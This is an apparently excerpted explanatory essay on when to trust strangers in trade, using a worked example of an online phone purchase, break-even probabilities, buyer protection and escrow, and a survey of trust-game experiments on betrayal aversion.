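How far a buyer should lean towards believing everyone or refusing everyone depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. The most accurate rule may not earn the most money. With the interviewers' results, in a market where 90% of sellers are honest, someone who judged by detail would be right 89% of the time, and someone who believed everybody would be right 90% of the time. But being cheated costs the phone buyer twice as much as missing a good deal, so judging by detail would earn an average of £75 per seller, compared with £70 for believing everybody.

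The lenient tree, the strict tree and a rule that considers only account age all fall between the extremes. The table gives each rule's average result per seller, calculated from the invented percentages for account age and the photograph, assuming the two cues are independent.

| Share of sellers who cheat | Buy from everyone | Lenient tree | Account age only | Strict tree | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
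| 5% | **£85** | £84 | £74 | £50 | £0 |
| 10% | £70 | **£75** | £68 | £47 | £0 |
| 30% | £10 | £37 | **£44** | £33 | £0 |
| 60% | −£80 | −£19 | £8 | **£13** | £0 |
| 90% | −£170 | −£75 | −£28 | −£7 | **£0** |

Each rule is best in one row, where it leads to the same purchases as a full Bayesian calculation with these two cues. Buying from everyone is best if fewer than about 6% of sellers cheat, the lenient tree from there to 20%, account age alone from 20% to 50%, the strict tree from 50% to 80%, and refusing everyone above that. A buyer who knows roughly which range the market falls in can follow the rule for that range and skip the calculation.

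The boundaries depend on the stakes. If a partial refund cut the loss to £100, buying from everyone would be best if fewer than 11% of sellers were cheats, and refusing everyone would be best only if more than 89% were.

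## From a probability to a decision to trust

A rule for choosing sellers is worth following if the sellers it picks are likely enough to be honest, given the money at stake. Coleman thought people also decide this way, trusting a seller if their estimate of the chance of honesty is above the break-even probability and otherwise refusing.

A fair test has to allow for people who dislike risk. Someone who would refuse to toss a coin for $5 will also want better than even odds before trusting a stranger with $5. Researchers therefore need to know how likely each participant thinks the stranger is to repay, and how likely a win would have to be before the participant accepted a gamble with the same stakes that depended only on chance.

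### Trusting at poor odds

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning collected both numbers in the two 2009 studies that found players too pessimistic about being repaid. Dunning and colleagues report the results.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of repayment | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning required for the gamble | 62% | 75% |
| Participants whose estimate met their own requirement | 30% | 30% |
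| Participants who trusted | 64% | 56% |

About twice as many people trusted as Coleman's condition predicts. Careless answers probably don't explain this, because if people had picked both numbers at random, the estimate would have met the requirement about half the time. Carelessness would therefore have raised the 30% who met it rather than lowered it. Most partners repaid, so those who trusted did well, though most of them hadn't expected to.

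In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) told participants the odds that a partner would repay their trust, so that participants did not have to guess. They first asked 77 students whether they would repay a partner who trusted them, then sorted 75 of these students into two groups, one in which 80% had chosen to repay and one in which 46% had. Each new participant learned the rate for their partner's group and decided whether to hand over $5 in the hope of getting $10 back, and whether to bet $5 at the same odds on a ball drawn from an urn.

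| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted the partner | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

At 46%, handing over the $5 returns $4.60 on average, so even someone indifferent to risk should have kept it. Most people avoided that bet when the outcome depended on a ball but accepted it when it depended on a person.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning stress that better odds raised betting sharply and trust only slightly. The difference between the two responses was too large to attribute to chance, but odds may still affect trust. The rise in trust from 54% to 70% would matter if it were real, and 75 participants were too few to tell whether it was.

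Other evidence supports Coleman more. In *Decomposing Trust*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) compared a trust game with versions that each removed one or more possible influences, such as the risk of betrayal. They concluded that beliefs about repayment are a key driver of trust, and that other motives matter only when those beliefs are optimistic enough. So people may trust a stranger even if they think the odds are slightly poor, but probably not if they are almost sure of being cheated.

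People may also make their estimates without considering the seller's incentives. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* describes two experiments in which players focused on what they themselves could win or lose, and often decided without finding out how much the other person stood to gain by cheating. A buyer who thinks only about the £200, and not about how easily the seller could keep it, makes the same mistake.

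### The insult in refusing

Dunning and his colleagues think people trust strangers partly because refusing feels rude. Keeping your $5 suggests you think your partner would have stolen it.

In a study unpublished as of 2025, Dunning and colleagues compared the trust game with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. In both games, if the player played safe, each got $5. If the player took the risk, each got $10 if the partner was honest, while a dishonest partner got $15 and left the player with nothing. Dunning and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a strict prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate does better by cooperating too.

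The 218 students made both decisions in one session, 10 to 15 minutes apart. In the two studies, 63% and 56% took the risk in the trust game, compared with 31% and 36% in the prisoner's dilemma. They also expected somewhat better behaviour from partners in the trust game, which explained only part of the gap. When the researchers told them that the two situations were essentially the same, many students looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires. Other people, who had only read the instructions, said the prisoner's dilemma was like poker or roulette. The trust game reminded them more of helping a colleague or giving a birthday present.

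A second experiment tested more directly whether players hand over money to avoid insulting their partner. In one version the partner decided whether to repay, and in the other the partner had to toss a coin. The coin gave players slightly better odds of being repaid, but only 44% handed over the money, compared with 67% when the partner decided. Players also thought it less rude to keep the money when a coin would decide, since doing so implied nothing about the partner's character.

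Generosity doesn't seem to be the reason. In another experiment that Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe, 57% of people trusted a partner, but only 25% bet the same amount on a coin toss, and 28% did when the toss also paid a stranger what the partner could have received. People weren't trying to impress anyone either, because they trusted just as often when nobody could see their choice. Of those who trusted, 41% said they didn't want to or had mixed feelings about it, but only 18% said they shouldn't or had mixed feelings about whether they should.

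Coleman's sum can include this discomfort. If refusing feels as bad as losing c, trusting is better when

p > (L − c) / (G + L)

The average participant in the first 2009 study wanted a 62% chance of winning, so they counted a $5 loss as heavily as a gain of about $8.16 (5 × 62/38). If they estimated their chance at 45%, they would trust only if c were at least $2.24.

If refusing the phone seller felt as bad as losing £2, the break-even probability would fall only from 67% to 66%. If the discomfort grew with the stakes and reached £90, it would fall to 37%. Experiments with $5 stakes can't show which case is closer to the truth. When researchers asked participants why they had trusted, the most common answer was "It's only $5", although the same people had often refused to bet $5 on a lottery.

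Dishonest sellers can exploit this reluctance. In research on financial advisers, clients found it harder to reject advice after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, because rejecting it seemed to question the adviser's honesty. A phone seller who writes "I'd understand if you didn't trust me" may put a buyer in the same position. A buyer who says they always pay through the site can refuse a bank transfer without accusing anyone.

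### The cost of betrayal

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) found that people are more cautious about taking a risk on a person than on chance. Each player could take a certain $10 or a risk that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. Compared with the certain $10, a player could gain $5 or lose $2, so the break-even probability of a good outcome was 2/7, or 29%.

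Players named the lowest chance of a good result at which they would take the risk, without knowing the true chance. If the true chance was at least that high, they took the risk at the true odds. Otherwise they got the $10. This rewards honest answers, because naming a higher figure than you need only makes you miss risks you would have liked to take.

| What decided the result | Average lowest acceptable chance |
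|---|---|
| Another person, who gained $7 by cheating | 54% |
| Chance, with the same payments to another person | 32% |
| Chance, with nobody else involved | 37% |

Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the difference betrayal aversion. They argued that being cheated hurts in itself, as well as costing money. If we treat the averages as one person's answers, we can use the break-even formula to calculate the size of the effect. A player who needs a 54% chance of gaining $5 acts as though the loss were $5.87, whereas one who needs 32% acts as though it were $2.35. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found a similar pattern in six countries, including Brazil, China and Turkey.

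This raises the break-even probability. If being cheated by the phone seller hurt as much as losing another £50, the break-even probability would be 250/350, or just over 71%, and a buyer whose probability was 71% would narrowly refuse.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that both findings hold because the experiments gave people different decisions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players set terms in advance for a whole pool of possible partners, so they could guard against betrayal without snubbing anybody. In the 2009 studies, people made a yes-or-no decision about one person. In a separate experiment, over 60% of players handed over the money when they had already been assigned a partner, compared with about 35% when they knew they would get a partner only if they handed it over.

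The payments also differed. If the player refused to trust, the partner still got $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study but nothing in the 2009 studies, so some players there may have trusted to avoid seeming mean. However, most people still trusted in the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, where refusing left the partner with $5.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, doubt that betrayal caused the higher figures. Many people dislike unknown probabilities, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser thought this couldn't affect the answers. Li and colleagues show that it can if people consider all the possible true rates together instead of one at a time. In one of their worked examples, a person dislikes unknown probabilities and is more pessimistic about partners than about chance, but has no special dislike of betrayal. That person does best by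 naming 73% in the trust game and 39% when chance decides.

They then ran a trust game using a method that separates attitudes to unknown odds from estimates of the odds, and found no betrayal aversion. People did respond less to differences in likelihood when a partner could betray them, preferring to rely on a person when a good result was unlikely and on chance when it was likely. Participants in the 2011 experiment behaved a little like this, although they knew the odds and the difference at 80% could easily be random variation.

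Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, also found no betrayal aversion in two studies with 841 participants, who risked more on a partner than on a matched lottery. However, Li and colleagues mention a 2016 replication of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment that used clearer instructions and got the same result. People seem to name higher odds for a person than for a lottery, but the reason is still in dispute.

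A buyer scrolling through listings is not yet dealing with a particular seller and can be as strict as they like. After a friendly exchange of messages with one seller, they may pay despite a risk they would have rejected earlier. They could protect themselves by setting their terms before contacting anyone.

### Whether a calculated risk is trust

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that "trust" is the wrong word for calculated reliance in business. People who do business weigh the risk of being cheated against the gain and arrange safeguards, so he thought describing this as trust added nothing to describing it as risk. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, notes that Williamson made an exception for close personal relationships, which he thought nobody should explain by calculation. Coliva, for different reasons, also denied that a buyer who pays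 because of a calculation is trusting the seller.

The objection depends partly on how "trust" is defined. By the definition Mayer and his colleagues use, a buyer who pays at a 71% chance that the seller is honest does trust the seller. The calculation gives the buyer a reason to expect good behaviour, but the seller could still cheat and keep the £200.

Williamson was right that some trust doesn't come from calculation, but he seems to have been wrong to expect it only among friends and family. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found it among anonymous students who would never meet again.

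The legal scholar Richard Craswell defended the calculating approach differently. He said that people may have other reasons for trusting, but if they always act as a calculating person would, economists can ignore those reasons. The experiments weaken this defence, because about twice as many people trusted as their own figures justified.

Furlong describes a sociological alternative in which trust is a shared norm, like the rule that drivers give way to traffic from the right. No driver could calculate the rule, because what each should do depends on what the others expect. Dunning and colleagues similarly suggest that a habit of trusting strangers may be rational for a community even when an individual can't justify it. Children might learn such a norm without knowing its purpose. In an Austrian experiment with bags of toys, about 70% of ten-year-olds trusted another child, compared with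 27% of kindergarten children. Few children of either age gave toys away when they could expect nothing in return, so the older ones weren't simply more generous.

A norm like this works only where most people honour trust. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, only 9 of the 31 people in the partner's role did so, and a community with a similar rate would lose little by being suspicious.

### Changing the sum

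A buyer who can't improve their estimate of the seller can often reduce what they stand to lose. Williamson explained that a deal may be worthwhile where general safeguards are strong but not where they are weak. In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, James (2001) objects that Coleman's model offers only a choice between trusting and walking away, although people can also buy insurance or check what the other person is doing.

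Suppose the phone buyer pays through the platform, which will refund all but £20 if the phone never arrives. The loss falls from £200 to £20, and the break-even probability from 67% to

20 / (100 + 20) = 17%

With protection, a vague prior is good enough. The buyer who knew nothing and gave honesty a probability of 1/2 should have refused without protection, but now gains £40 on average. Even the buyer who listed honest, careless and fraudulent sellers, and so gave honesty only 1/3, gains £20. The buyer couldn't learn from fraud statistics whether 2% or 5% of sellers cheat, but an ordinary protected purchase gains £98 on average if the rate is 2% and £94 if it is 5%.

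A buyer who pays by bank transfer loses the platform's guarantee, so their threshold returns to 67%. The seller's request also gives them a reason for doubt. The obvious reply is to offer to pay through the site, and perhaps to cover the fee.

Suppose the protection costs a non-refundable £10. It wastes £10 if the seller is honest and saves a net £170 if not, so it is worth buying if the chance of being cheated is above 10/180, or 5.6%. A buyer who is 98% sure the seller is honest would do slightly better on average without it, but if a request for a transfer lowers that confidence to 71%, the protection is well worth the fee.

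Inspection works similarly. If a £15 train fare lets the buyer see the phone before paying, and seeing it shows for certain whether the seller is honest, the buyer gains £85 from an honest seller and loses £15 otherwise. With a 71% chance that the seller is honest, the trip is worth £56 on average, compared with £13 for paying without seeing the phone.

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the buyer confirms that the phone has arrived. A refund mainly reduces the buyer's loss, but escrow also stops a seller who sends nothing from collecting the money. Dishonest sellers then have less reason to advertise where escrow is used, so escrow could raise the probability that a seller is honest as well as lower the probability the buyer needs before trusting one.

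Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser's *The Elasticity of Trust* examines how much arrangements that reduce the cost of betrayal encourage trust. It reports laboratory experiments in Kuwait, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and the United States. Trust responded more to both the likelihood and the cost of betrayal in the two Western countries than in the three Gulf countries. Attitudes to risk and betrayal explained part of the difference.

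A guarantee may therefore persuade fewer people than the arithmetic suggests. A buyer who gets a refund has still been cheated. If being cheated hurts as much as losing £50, protection lowers the break-even probability only to 70/170, or 41%, rather than to 17%. That is still far below the 71% the same buyer would need without protection.

The buyer must also rely on the platform to pay. If it might refuse a claim, the expected loss from a dishonest seller rises.

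| Chance that the platform pays the claim | Expected loss if the seller cheats | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £20 | 17% |
| 90% | £38 | 28% |
| 50% | £110 | 52% |
| 0% | £200 | 67% |

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the same point about the police and the courts, in a passage that Furlong quotes. People buy and sell their services too, and we have to ask why they will do what they have agreed to do. With buyer protection, the buyer has to trust the platform instead of the seller, but the platform is usually easier to judge. It has settled many claims, it expects to be in business next year, and other customers will have complained if it doesn't pay. A seller who joined yesterday offers none of this evidence, and neither does an escrow website that the seller recommends.
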